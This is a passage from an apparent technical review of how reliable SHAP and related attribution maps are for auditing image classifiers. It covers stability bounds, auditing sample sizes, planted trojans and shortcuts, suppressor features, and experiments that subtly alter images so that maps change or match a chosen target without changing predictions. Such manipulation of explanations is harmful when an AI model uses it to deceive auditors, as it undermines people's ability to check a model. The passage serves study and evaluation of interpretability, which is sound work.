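If two classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.01 on any image, including masked ones, no patch's attribution can differ by more than 0.02. For an image with 196 patches, the Euclidean length of the change across all patches is at most 0.28. These limits are useful when a hospital runs a compressed version of a classifier that an auditor has already examined. Lin and colleagues note that attributions should stay similar after accurate compression. But with the usual ways of filling masked patches, comparing the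 two versions on ordinary test images is not enough, because the limits also require close agreement on masked images.

They also give a limit for fills that are only sometimes realistic. Suppose that two classifiers differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on realistic images, that no score exceeds $B$ in size, and that a filled image is realistic with probability $Q$. For any group of visible parts, the average scores of the two classifiers then differ by at most

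$$\varepsilon Q + 2B(1-Q).$$

If the classifiers agree exactly on realistic images and $B$ is 1, the limit is 0.2 when 90% of the fills are realistic and 1.8 when 10% are. A larger share of realistic fills therefore leaves less room for manipulation, even if some fills are still unrealistic.

For a small change to the image rather than the classifier, the limit is

$$\lVert \phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\rVert \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

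where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change with the input. Unlike the result for gradient maps, this does not depend on curvature. The score $x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ from the earlier example has $L=2$, although its gradient changes very rapidly.

The matching fill has a weaker guarantee against changes to the image, although its guarantee against changes to the classifier is stronger. Its limit replaces $L$ with $L + 2BM$, where $M$ measures how quickly the likely content of the hidden parts changes with the visible parts. $M$ is 0 if the pixels are independent, but it can be large if one pixel is almost a combination of the others, as is common in images. In the two-pixel example, $M$ is infinite because even a tiny change in $a$ requires a different $b$.

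All these limits describe the worst case, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they are often far too loose. Suppose every pixel in a 224 × 224 image changes by one of the 255 steps between black and white, which nobody would notice. The length of the total change is 0.88. With $L=1$, the theorem's reasoning allows any single attribution to change by 1.76. If the score is a probability, every attribution is between −1 and 1 and can't change by more than 2, so the limit excludes only changes between 1.76 and 2. Calculating $L$ for a realistic network also takes a lot of computation. Even so, the theory helped to predict the results of Lin and colleagues' experiments. Shapley values were more stable for networks trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to reduce $L$.

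The limits also assume that the fills are exact, although Lin and colleagues extend their analysis to sampling. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that if the method of estimating the fills is unstable, a small change in the model can make SHAP values jump. The values change continuously only if the model, the background data and the estimation method are all regular enough.

Lin and colleagues also compared the Shapley value with other ways of combining the scores. When they measured the total change across all groups of visible parts, the Shapley value was the most stable of the methods that satisfy completeness and keep each attribution between the part's smallest and largest contributions. Hiding one part of the full image was much less stable, because it uses only two scores and doesn't average out their errors. But if an adversary can change every score by the same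 maximum amount, both methods have the same limit on how much the attributions can change, $2\sqrt d$ times that amount. The averaging in SHAP therefore protects better against scattered errors than against deliberate changes.

### How many examples it takes to check an explanation

The limits on SHAP maps do little to help an auditor who cannot query the classifier and receives only a sample of predictions with their explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated how large this sample must be when each explanation is a simple rule for a region around the image. The local loss is the proportion of images in the region for which the rule and the classifier give different predictions. The auditor sets a threshold for acceptable loss, $\gamma$, and tries to estimate the proportion of explanations whose local loss is at least $\gamma$.

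The difficulty depends on the locality $\lambda$, which is the smallest probability that a random image falls inside an explanation's region. Let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, one for the threshold $\gamma$ and one for the estimated proportion. For any auditing method, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the method fails with a probability of at least one third if the number of examples is at most

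$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For a small $\epsilon$, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. If the regions become ten times smaller, the auditor needs about ten times as many examples.

An auditor with only a few examples from each region cannot make up for this by combining weak evidence from many regions. The proof shows this by constructing classifiers whose explanations fail at slightly different rates, but for which a few examples from any one region give no information about the difference. When the regions are large, the auditor can succeed by dividing the sample in two and using one half to test the rules supplied for the other. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about $1/\epsilon_2^2 + 1/(\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2)$ examples, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the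 tolerances for the threshold and the proportion.

Regions can be extremely small in high dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the middle sphere has the opposite label to the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule on a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in that region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With only 20 dimensions, that is less than one example in a billion. They have not measured the regions for real image classifiers, but they argue that these are also tiny because a map that fits one photograph rarely applies to another.

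In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) support this negative result for explanations of the form "every image in this region gets the same label". They study how many examples it takes to estimate the average label around each point, and show that having many separate regions can make this very hard or impossible. Even complete knowledge of the classifier may not be enough, because the averages also depend on how often different images occur. An auditor checking such an explanation therefore needs information about the data as well as the model.

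None of these results directly covers SHAP. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg state that Shapley methods fall outside their definition, so the lower bound does not prove that SHAP maps are hard to check, though falling outside the definition does not make them easier to check either.

The two-pixel example shows that even an unlimited number of real images may not be enough to check a SHAP map. Suppose a developer reports attributions of 1 and 0 for the image (1, 1), computed with a baseline of 0. These are correct if $c=0$ and wrong if $c=1$, but the model makes the same predictions on real images in both cases. With the matching fill, the correct attributions depend only on realistic images and their scores, so an auditor with enough data could in principle detect a false map. An auditor who may submit an unrealistic image can check the baseline map with one query, because the score at (1,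 0) is $1-c$.

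## Tests on classifiers with planted flaws

The theory shows that SHAP maps can mislead, but not how often they do for trained image classifiers. This is hard to measure on an ordinary classifier because nobody knows for certain which parts of an image it relies on. Researchers therefore plant a flaw. For example, they add a text marker to all the training images with one label, train the classifier, and check that adding the marker to other images switches the prediction to that label. They then know that the classifier uses the marker and where it is, so they can score a map by how well it highlights the marker.

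Such a score measures whether the map would lead an auditor to the flaw, not how accurately the software estimated the Shapley values, which remain unknown. Even an exact SHAP map might concentrate on two of the marker's three letters and give some credit to the lung.

### The trojan benchmark

A trojan is a planted flaw that makes a network predict wrongly when a particular feature, the trigger, is present. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To test attribution methods, they used the four whose trigger is a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley emoji made the network predict "bullfrog" for any image, and a clownfish made it predict "albatross". A green star made it classify wallets as orangutans, and a strawberry made it classify red wolves as geese. These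 triggers worked on 92% to 98% of the images they were meant for.

Casper and colleagues planted each one by pasting a 64 × 64 pixel picture into one in every 3,000 training images (each 224 × 224 pixels), changing the label, and training the network for two more passes through the data. They varied the picture's colours and position, and blurred its borders so that the network would not just learn to react to sharp edges. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points. They also planted the same four triggers in a VGG-19, an older convolutional network.

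They then ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum software library on 100 images containing a trigger. Four of the methods belong to the SHAP family: KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP (Captum's version of Deep SHAP) and Shapley value sampling, which is a form of permutation sampling. They scored each attribution map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the classifier.

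Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how much the score changes at each position. Shapley value sampling, LIME, the plain gradient and two other methods beat the edge detector only modestly on average. KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP did not beat it on average.

The task suits occlusion because each trigger is a single compact object that largely determines the prediction. Occlusion would be less suitable for a classifier that responds to either of two markers. Suppose the score is 1 with one or both markers visible and 0 with neither. In an image with both, hiding one marker leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives each an attribution of 0, while the Shapley value gives each 0.5. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion works poorly for very small features, large features and sets of features.

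One objection to the benchmark is that pixel correlation is a harsh score. The trigger covers about 8% of the image. A map that highlights all of it evenly and nothing else has a correlation of 1, but a map that highlights half of it has 0.69. Highlighting a tenth of the trigger, perhaps the smiley's eyes and mouth, gives 0.30, although every highlighted pixel is correct. If half the trigger's pixels have positive attributions and the other half equally large negative ones, the correlation is 0, even if the rest of the map is blank. The score therefore penalises methods with fine-grained maps, such as GradientSHAP. But an edge detector also produces thin lines, so the harsh score explains why the methods have low correlations better than it explains why they lose to the edge detector.

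The settings probably explain part of KernelSHAP's result. With the same players and baseline, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same numbers, so any difference between their results would come from the estimation, not the Shapley value itself. The researchers used the implementations off the shelf, and KernelSHAP needs a great many scores per image before its estimates settle. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of what users get from standard software than of what SHAP could achieve with enough computation.

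The test gave every method an image that already contained the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trojan may not have. Casper and colleagues also tested nine tools that don't need such an image, because they generate pictures intended to provoke a given prediction. For each tool, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, 47% chose correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These percentages are not comparable with the correlations for attribution maps, but they show that some search is possible without a triggering image.

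### Networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had introduced the edge detector as a baseline five years earlier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They destroyed what a network had learned, rather than planting one cue, and checked whether its maps changed. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

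The plain gradient passed these tests, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by size of attribution stayed similar. But the signs of the attributions changed. When the researchers ranked the pixels by signed attribution, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looked only at the picture could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a valid one.

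Adebayo and colleagues did not test any SHAP method in 2018, but what caused this result also affects SHAP. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP multiply gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline. If the image is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is black, that difference is zero everywhere except on the digit. The map will therefore show the shape of the digit even if the gradients are random. KernelSHAP with a black baseline has the same problem.

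Later tests did include SHAP. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT SHAP maps change when the weights are randomized. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which proposes a Shapley method based on nested regions, reports the same test on a small network and synthetic images. Randomizing the weights completely degraded the maps of every method compared.

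Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a program that drew random noise would also pass. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that the test should not be used to rank methods. It shows that uninformative maps easily get high scores, and that parts of the network with large activations tend to keep a large influence on the output after the layers above them become random. A good map should therefore change only to a certain extent, and a method whose maps change more is not necessarily better.

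### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a more realistic flaw. They trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, using images in which every bird was pasted onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them in training, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background.

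This study included KernelSHAP, with 1,000 scores per image, and expected gradients (the method behind GradientSHAP), with 200 training images as baselines. The researchers compared each map with a mask that covered the background but not the animal, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They also used a more lenient reference, the same mask weighted by the method's own map of the background without an animal.

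| Method | Similarity to the background mask | Similarity to the lenient reference |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Expected gradients | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a shortcut of this kind. Scores against the lenient reference are weak support for this, because they mainly measure whether a method treats the background the same way with and without the animal. An edge detector would probably score well too. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when slight noise is added to the image, scored best against the lenient reference and almost worst against the plain mask. The plain mask scores are more informative, and both SHAP methods were about average on them. The background is also an easy target,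 since it fills much of the image and the researchers knew where to look.

The methods were less useful for other flaws. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network trained with the correct label, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. On a VGG-16 with partly random weights, KernelSHAP and expected gradients were among the better methods, while the maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods again barely changed.

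Another test compared two networks' maps of the same picture of clothing. One network was trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. For expected gradients, the two maps had a similarity of 0.71, although their pixel rankings had a correlation of only 0.002. For KernelSHAP, the similarity was 0.41 and the correlation was 0.034. An auditor who judged an expected gradients map by eye might therefore not notice that it came from the wrong network.

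The 2020 study also asked 54 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants saw predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, but no SHAP maps. The median ratings for these three methods were 2, 2 and 3 for the classifier that relied on backgrounds, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Participants rejected the classifiers with other flaws more firmly, mainly because the predictions were wrong. A shortcut usually leaves the predictions correct, so auditors usually can't detect it from wrong predictions.

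### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, dropped the assumption that the user knows what to look for. They planted three cues, each appearing with only one label: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The images were hand radiographs that show a child's stage of development, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The classifiers were a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50.

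The researchers called a network flawed if adding the cue switched more than 85% of the other images to the label paired with that cue, and sound if the figure was below 10% for every cue and label. They tested four attribution methods, none from the SHAP family. The table gives the structural similarity scores for the hospital tag from Integrated Gradients, the method closest to SHAP.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
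|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map and the tag's true location | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Sound network's map and the tag's true location | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Both networks' maps, images with the tag | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Both networks' maps, images without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The top two rows show a serious problem with using such maps to look for shortcuts. On the dog photographs, the map matched the tag almost as well when the network ignored the tag as when it relied on it. For the plain gradient, the match was slightly better when the network ignored the tag, at 0.76 against 0.71. Structural similarity also rewards two pictures for being blank in the same places, which probably raises all these scores. That makes the measure less able to show a difference, but it doesn't support the claim that a highlighted tag proves the network relies on it.

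The bottom row covers an auditor who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps do not reveal the flaw in this case. The numbers alone do not establish this, because a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps did differ. But an auditor normally has no sound network to compare with, and a different map does not show what is wrong. For the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew about the cue.

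More direct evidence comes from an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, the only attribution method; TCAV, which measures how strongly a label's score responds to a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes; or influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

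| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received the warning and used TCAV rejected the flawed classifier. SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the flawed classifier from 4 to 3 without lowering that of the sound one. However, a 3 means that the person is undecided, and an audit has to end in a decision. The experiment doesn't show how people would have done with SHAP maps, but a SHAP map of an image without the tag probably wouldn't have revealed the tag to them.

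The researchers advise users of attribution to start with a suspected cue, choose images that contain it, and compute the map for the label that goes with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the more optimistic argument that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Its method compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, so it is more useful for choosing an explanation method than for examining a single classifier.

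### Credit for features that carry no information

A feature can improve a classifier's predictions even if it contains no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Suppose the brightness of the lung in a radiograph is $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is the effect of disease and $d$ is the effect of the machine's exposure setting. An empty corner of the image has brightness $x_2 = d$. The corner contains no information about disease, but subtracting it from the lung removes the effect of exposure, so the ideal score is $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use the same two formulas to introduce the problem in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*.

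For an image with $s=1$ and $d=3$, the lung has a brightness of 4 and the corner has a brightness of 3. With a baseline of 0, their SHAP values are 4 and −3, so the corner's attribution is three times the size of the score. Filling hidden parts to match the visible ones reduces this effect but does not remove it. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, the expected score is 2 when only the lung is visible and 0 when only the corner is visible. The SHAP values are then 1.5 and −0.5.

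*cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as a form of collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become linked once their common effect is known. Disease and exposure are unrelated, but once we know the lung's brightness is 4, an exposure of 3 implies a disease effect of 1.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) presents an image benchmark built around suppressors. Each 64 × 64 pixel image contains a T-shaped figure, an L-shaped figure or both, each made of four blocks, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, the label depends on which figure is present. In a harder one, the figure can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. In another, both figures are always present, and the label depends on whether both are bright, both are dark, or one is bright and the other dark. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a background pixel next to the figure can act as a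 suppressor by helping the network subtract the noise from the figure.

The benchmark covered 16 attribution methods, including GradientSHAP, and three kinds of classifier: a linear model, a network without convolutions and a convolutional network. One of its scores was the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the figure. This score avoids part of the objection to pixel correlation, because a map that highlights a tenth of the figure and nothing else still gets a perfect score. Another score measured how far the attribution would have to move to match the figure.

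The maps were usually worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods on the task with moving figures and on the task with two figures. Clark and colleagues caution that the moving figures stood out unusually clearly, which helps an edge detector. They also found that classifiers with similar accuracy could have very different maps. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for running such benchmarks, reports the same susceptibility to suppressors.

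Whether these attributions are errors depends on what the reader wants to know. Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label, or if they built the data that way. A doctor who wants to know where the disease is visible needs this definition. An auditor usually wants to know what the classifier uses, and the classifier does use the corner. If a new machine crops the corner to black, the score in the example rises from 1 to 4, and the SHAP value of −3 correctly shows the size of the change. The benchmarks therefore show that an auditor should not take a highlighted background as proof that the background predicts the label, but they do not show that SHAP misdescribes the classifier when it highlights a suppressor.

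### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Clark and colleagues mostly used default settings, which might have put SHAP at a disadvantage. Gjølbye and colleagues removed this objection in 2025 by tuning every method separately for each dataset, task and level of noise. They used the same figures and a second dataset of 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. The tuning could select KernelSHAP as a special case of LIME, and GradientSHAP was included as a separate method. The classifiers were again one network with convolutions and one without.

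Tuning did not solve the problem. The researchers' own method, PatternLocal, clearly beat the other attribution methods on the tasks with two figures and with moving figures. For moving figures on smoothed noise, even PatternLocal was no better than an edge detector. On the brain scans, edge detectors failed in the examples shown because the lesions had no clear edges, which suggests that the detectors' earlier success depended partly on the artificial shapes. The tuning also used the true locations of the figures, which an auditor of a real classifier does not have, so the results are closer to the best the methods can do than to what an auditor would get.

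PatternLocal starts from a simple linear approximation of the classifier, such as the one LIME fits. It then measures how strongly each feature varies with the approximation's output across similar training images. In the radiograph example, the output is $s$, which varies with the lung but not with the corner, so the corner gets 0. This is the right answer for the doctor, but it hides from the auditor that cropping the corner would change the score.

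Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a classifier that cannot use part of the image, which is the opposite of planting a shortcut. They trained a network similar to VGG-16 on ImageNet and permanently set some of its weights to zero, so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no effect on the score. The correct label was still among the network's top five predictions for 87% of images. They then tested Grad-CAM and seven related methods on images with one object in the visible part and another in the unused part. All but one of the methods highlighted the unused part. On a scale from 0 (no attribution in the unused part) to 100 (all of it there), Grad-CAM scored about 22 and the worst method more than 50.

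Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests of 2018, so this result shows that a method can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test SHAP, but the null-player axiom implies that, with a fixed baseline, any player wholly inside the unused region has an exact Shapley value of 0. GradientSHAP also gives 0, because the gradient there is zero. The region could still receive nonzero values if a superpixel crosses its border, if KernelSHAP has sampling error, or if masked parts are filled in to match the visible ones.

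Most of these tests used convolutional networks, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the randomisation test on a transformer designed to produce its own maps, and randomising the weights greatly changed the maps. This result is encouraging for the design but provides little evidence about SHAP. The red-marker experiment of October 2026 by Nagarajan and colleagues is more relevant, because the Shapley values gave the planted marker credit in both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. But the researchers had selected images that favour this result, and they did not test whether people would find the marker on the maps.

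### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws tend to be stronger than natural ones. The pasted triggers in the trojan benchmark worked at least 92% of the time, and the 2022 study accepted a network as flawed only above 85%. If a hospital's classifier relied mainly on the lung and a marker raised the score by 0.05, a correct SHAP map would show the marker in a faint colour that is easy to mistake for sampling error. This is why Casper and colleagues suspect that finding trojans may be much easier than finding real bugs. Their benchmark also included weaker trojans with natural triggers, such as a fork on a table that made the network predict "cicada". These worked only 31% to 43% of the time, but the test of attribution methods left them out.

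Other differences make the tests harder than an audit. The tests score each map separately, while an auditor can look at hundreds. A faint spot is easier to notice when it appears in the same corner of every map. An auditor can also follow up a suspicion by hiding the marker and checking whether the classifier's score changes, which a test of maps alone doesn't allow.

An auditor who has the training data can reduce the uncertainty by planting the suspected kind of flaw in a copy of the classifier. For a possible scanner shortcut, the auditor would train one copy on images in which a faint scanner-like texture goes with one label, and a second copy on images in which the texture is equally common for all labels. If the chosen SHAP settings produce similar maps for both copies, a clean map of the hospital's classifier is not evidence that it ignores the scanner.

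## Experiments that deliberately change an explanation

The planted-flaw tests measured whether an unmanipulated map reveals a known flaw. Other experiments start with an ordinary classifier and measure how much someone can change its map without changing the prediction. Most alter the image slightly and leave the classifier unchanged, so they exploit the curvature of the classifier's score. Only some of these experiments tested SHAP.

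### Small changes to a photograph

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an image's explanation fragile if another image looks the same to a person and gets the same label but has a substantially different map. They altered 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly, and compared each photograph's maps before and after. The maps came from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the forerunner of Deep SHAP. Every photograph kept its label, and the network's confidence did not change significantly.

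One measure is how many of the 1,000 pixels with the largest attributions, about 2% of the image, remain in the top 1,000 after the image is changed. After a small random change to every pixel, fewer than 300 remained on average, for all three methods. Two unrelated attribution maps would share about 20. Deliberate changes reduced the overlap much further.

The overlap can collapse if every bright spot moves a pixel or two, even though the map looks the same to a viewer. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also measured how far the centre of the highlighted area moved, and found that this matched visible changes best. By this measure, random changes had little effect because they scrambled a map's details but left its overall shape intact, whereas deliberate changes moved the highlighted area. In one example, the maps from all three methods shifted from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.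 There is no average result for changes aimed at a particular area, because each image needs its own target.

Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to change on every measure. Maps of the small CIFAR-10 photographs were more stable than maps of ImageNet photographs, which fits the researchers' explanation that many tiny effects add up when an image has many pixels. Explanations that list influential training images were fragile too. In a test on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

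Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the explanation methods are broken, because each gradient map correctly describes the slope of the score at its own image. The network behaves differently at the original and altered images, even though they are nearly identical. This defence is sound, but it is not much help to an auditor, who usually examines one radiograph to learn about similar ones. A map that is correct for only one radiograph does not give the auditor that information.

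### Maps that match a chosen target

Whereas Ghorbani and colleagues mostly tried to make maps different, Dombrowski and colleagues tried to make them match a target chosen in advance. They tested six explanation methods on a VGG-16, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each method, and altered each image so that its map would resemble that of an unrelated one. For example, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat. In another demonstration, they made the map display the words "this explanation was manipulated".

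All the classifications stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output, taking all the class probabilities together, was about 0.001. The new maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals, as measured by structural similarity, correlation and mean squared error. Dombrowski and colleagues obtained comparable results for gradient maps on three other networks (ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121) and succeeded in changing layer-wise relevance propagation maps on CIFAR-10.

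None of the six methods was SHAP. The plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients use the gradient fairly directly. The other three, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, pass signals back through the network by modified rules. The result for Guided Backpropagation is surprising because Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights. A map can apparently be insensitive to what the network has learned and still be very sensitive to image changes that a person would barely notice.

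This experiment is more worrying for an audit than the earlier one, because a scrambled map might make an auditor suspicious, while a tidy map that highlights a plausible part of the image probably would not. The experiment does not show how often an auditor would be fooled, since the classifiers had no planted flaw and nobody had to judge them from the maps. The claim that the changes are hard to see rests on similarity scores and the researchers' own inspection, not on a test with other viewers.

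### DeepLIFT SHAP on two networks

The most direct evidence about SHAP comes from *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025). They tested DeepLIFT SHAP, the gradient and Integrated Gradients on two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They altered photographs from a subset of 500 classes at many strengths, and added random noise at matching strengths for comparison.

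They measured how much a map changed by summing the absolute differences between the old and new attributions and dividing by the total size of the old ones. They also recorded the average change in the probability of the label the network originally predicted. The table shows their results for DeepLIFT SHAP at the weakest setting, a middle one and the strongest.

| Network and strength | Map change, deliberate | Map change, noise | Confidence change, deliberate | Confidence change, noise |
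|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, weakest | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| ResNet-18, middle | 78.2% | 69.0% | 5.0 points | 2.1 points |
| ResNet-18, strongest | 110.6% | 96.4% | 16.8 points | 6.9 points |
| ViT-B/16, weakest | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| ViT-B/16, middle | 149.0% | 85.6% | 5.1 points | 1.1 points |
| ViT-B/16, strongest | 188.8% | 122.0% | 13.0 points | 2.7 points |

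Some reference points help in interpreting these percentages. If every attribution doubles, the change is 100%, although the map looks the same once the software has rescaled the colours. A map that goes blank also changes by 100%. If the old and new maps have the same total magnitude of attribution but highlight entirely different pixels, the change is 200%. Two unrelated maps whose attributions follow the same bell curve around zero would differ by about 141%. The 149% for the vision transformer is therefore roughly what two unrelated maps would produce, although some of it may come from larger attributions rather than different locations.

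The measure also does not account for whether attribution stays within the same object. Suppose a text marker covers 400 pixels, each with an attribution of 0.001. If half the pixels rise to 0.002 and the other half fall to 0, the change is 100%, but the marker's total is still 0.4 and an auditor would still see it. Pesce and colleagues did not measure regional totals, so their results show that pixel-level maps are unstable but not that a highlighted object would disappear.

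They conclude that their method clearly outperforms noise. At equal strength, it does in most cases. The exceptions are on the ResNet-18, where noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps more whenever only a small share of the image's features was altered. But equal strength isn't the fairest comparison, because the deliberate changes also affected the network's confidence more.

If we instead compare cases with a similar change in confidence, the advantage of deliberate changes over noise mostly disappears. On the ResNet-18, noise that changed the confidence by 6.9 points changed the map by 96.4%, while deliberate changes that changed the confidence by 7.1 points changed the map by at most 91.1%. On the vision transformer, when both changed the confidence by 1.1 points, noise changed the map by 85.6% and a deliberate alteration changed it by 71.9%. At higher strengths, each changed the map by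 122% and the confidence by just under 3 points. The noisy images were also slightly more similar to the originals.

The study is therefore stronger evidence that DeepLIFT SHAP maps are unstable than that changing them takes a special method. The instability may matter more to an auditor, because noise can occur without an attacker. The experiment did not address whether a hospital's scanner produces enough noise to matter.

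*EXIAA* also overstates how little the predictions change. Its abstract says that explanations can be changed dramatically "without changing the predictive probabilities". This is roughly right for the weaker alterations, but not for a change of 16.8 points. Pesce and colleagues note that only the strongest settings exceed 10 points and that most of the others stay below 5 on average. They do not report how many images kept their label. Some labels could switch even when the average change is small, because a photograph with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for two labels needs only a tiny change to switch.

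To check whether the alterations were visible, they measured the structural similarity between the altered and original images and reported high scores. However, they chose strengths ranging from unrecognisable to "quite visible", and did not test at what point people begin to notice the alterations. The largest changes in the maps therefore come from the most visible alterations.

The vision transformer's maps changed more than the ResNet-18's at every strength, while its confidence changed by a similar amount or less. At the middle strength, DeepLIFT SHAP was the least stable of the three methods on the transformer, at 149% compared with 102% for the gradient and 95% for Integrated Gradients, possibly because a transformer multiplies signals from different patches, which is far from the nearly linear behaviour that Deep SHAP assumes. On the ResNet-18, all three methods were between 76%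 and 85%. The gradient's figures are not fully comparable with the others because its maps discard the signs of the attributions.

### Audio, text and medical images

The same weakness appears outside image classification. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, tested three networks that detect computer-generated songs. They altered 100 recordings and compared maps from Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation before and after the changes. These maps show the times and frequencies that the network supposedly relied on. The maps changed substantially while the predictions stayed the same. The researchers' own alterations also received high quality scores from software that estimates how a recording sounds to people.

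The three networks differed greatly in how easily their maps could be changed. A standard audio transformer had an average rank of 3.0, a convolutional network 4.2, and a newer network designed for long recordings 7.8, with lower ranks meaning easier to change. Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that networks based on attention are more vulnerable to steering than convolutional ones, but the most resistant network also uses attention. The larger changes on the transformer in *EXIAA* may likewise be due to that particular network rather than to transformers in general.

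*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports targeted changes to explanation maps for CLIP, a model that links images with text. The changes again preserved the model's predictions.

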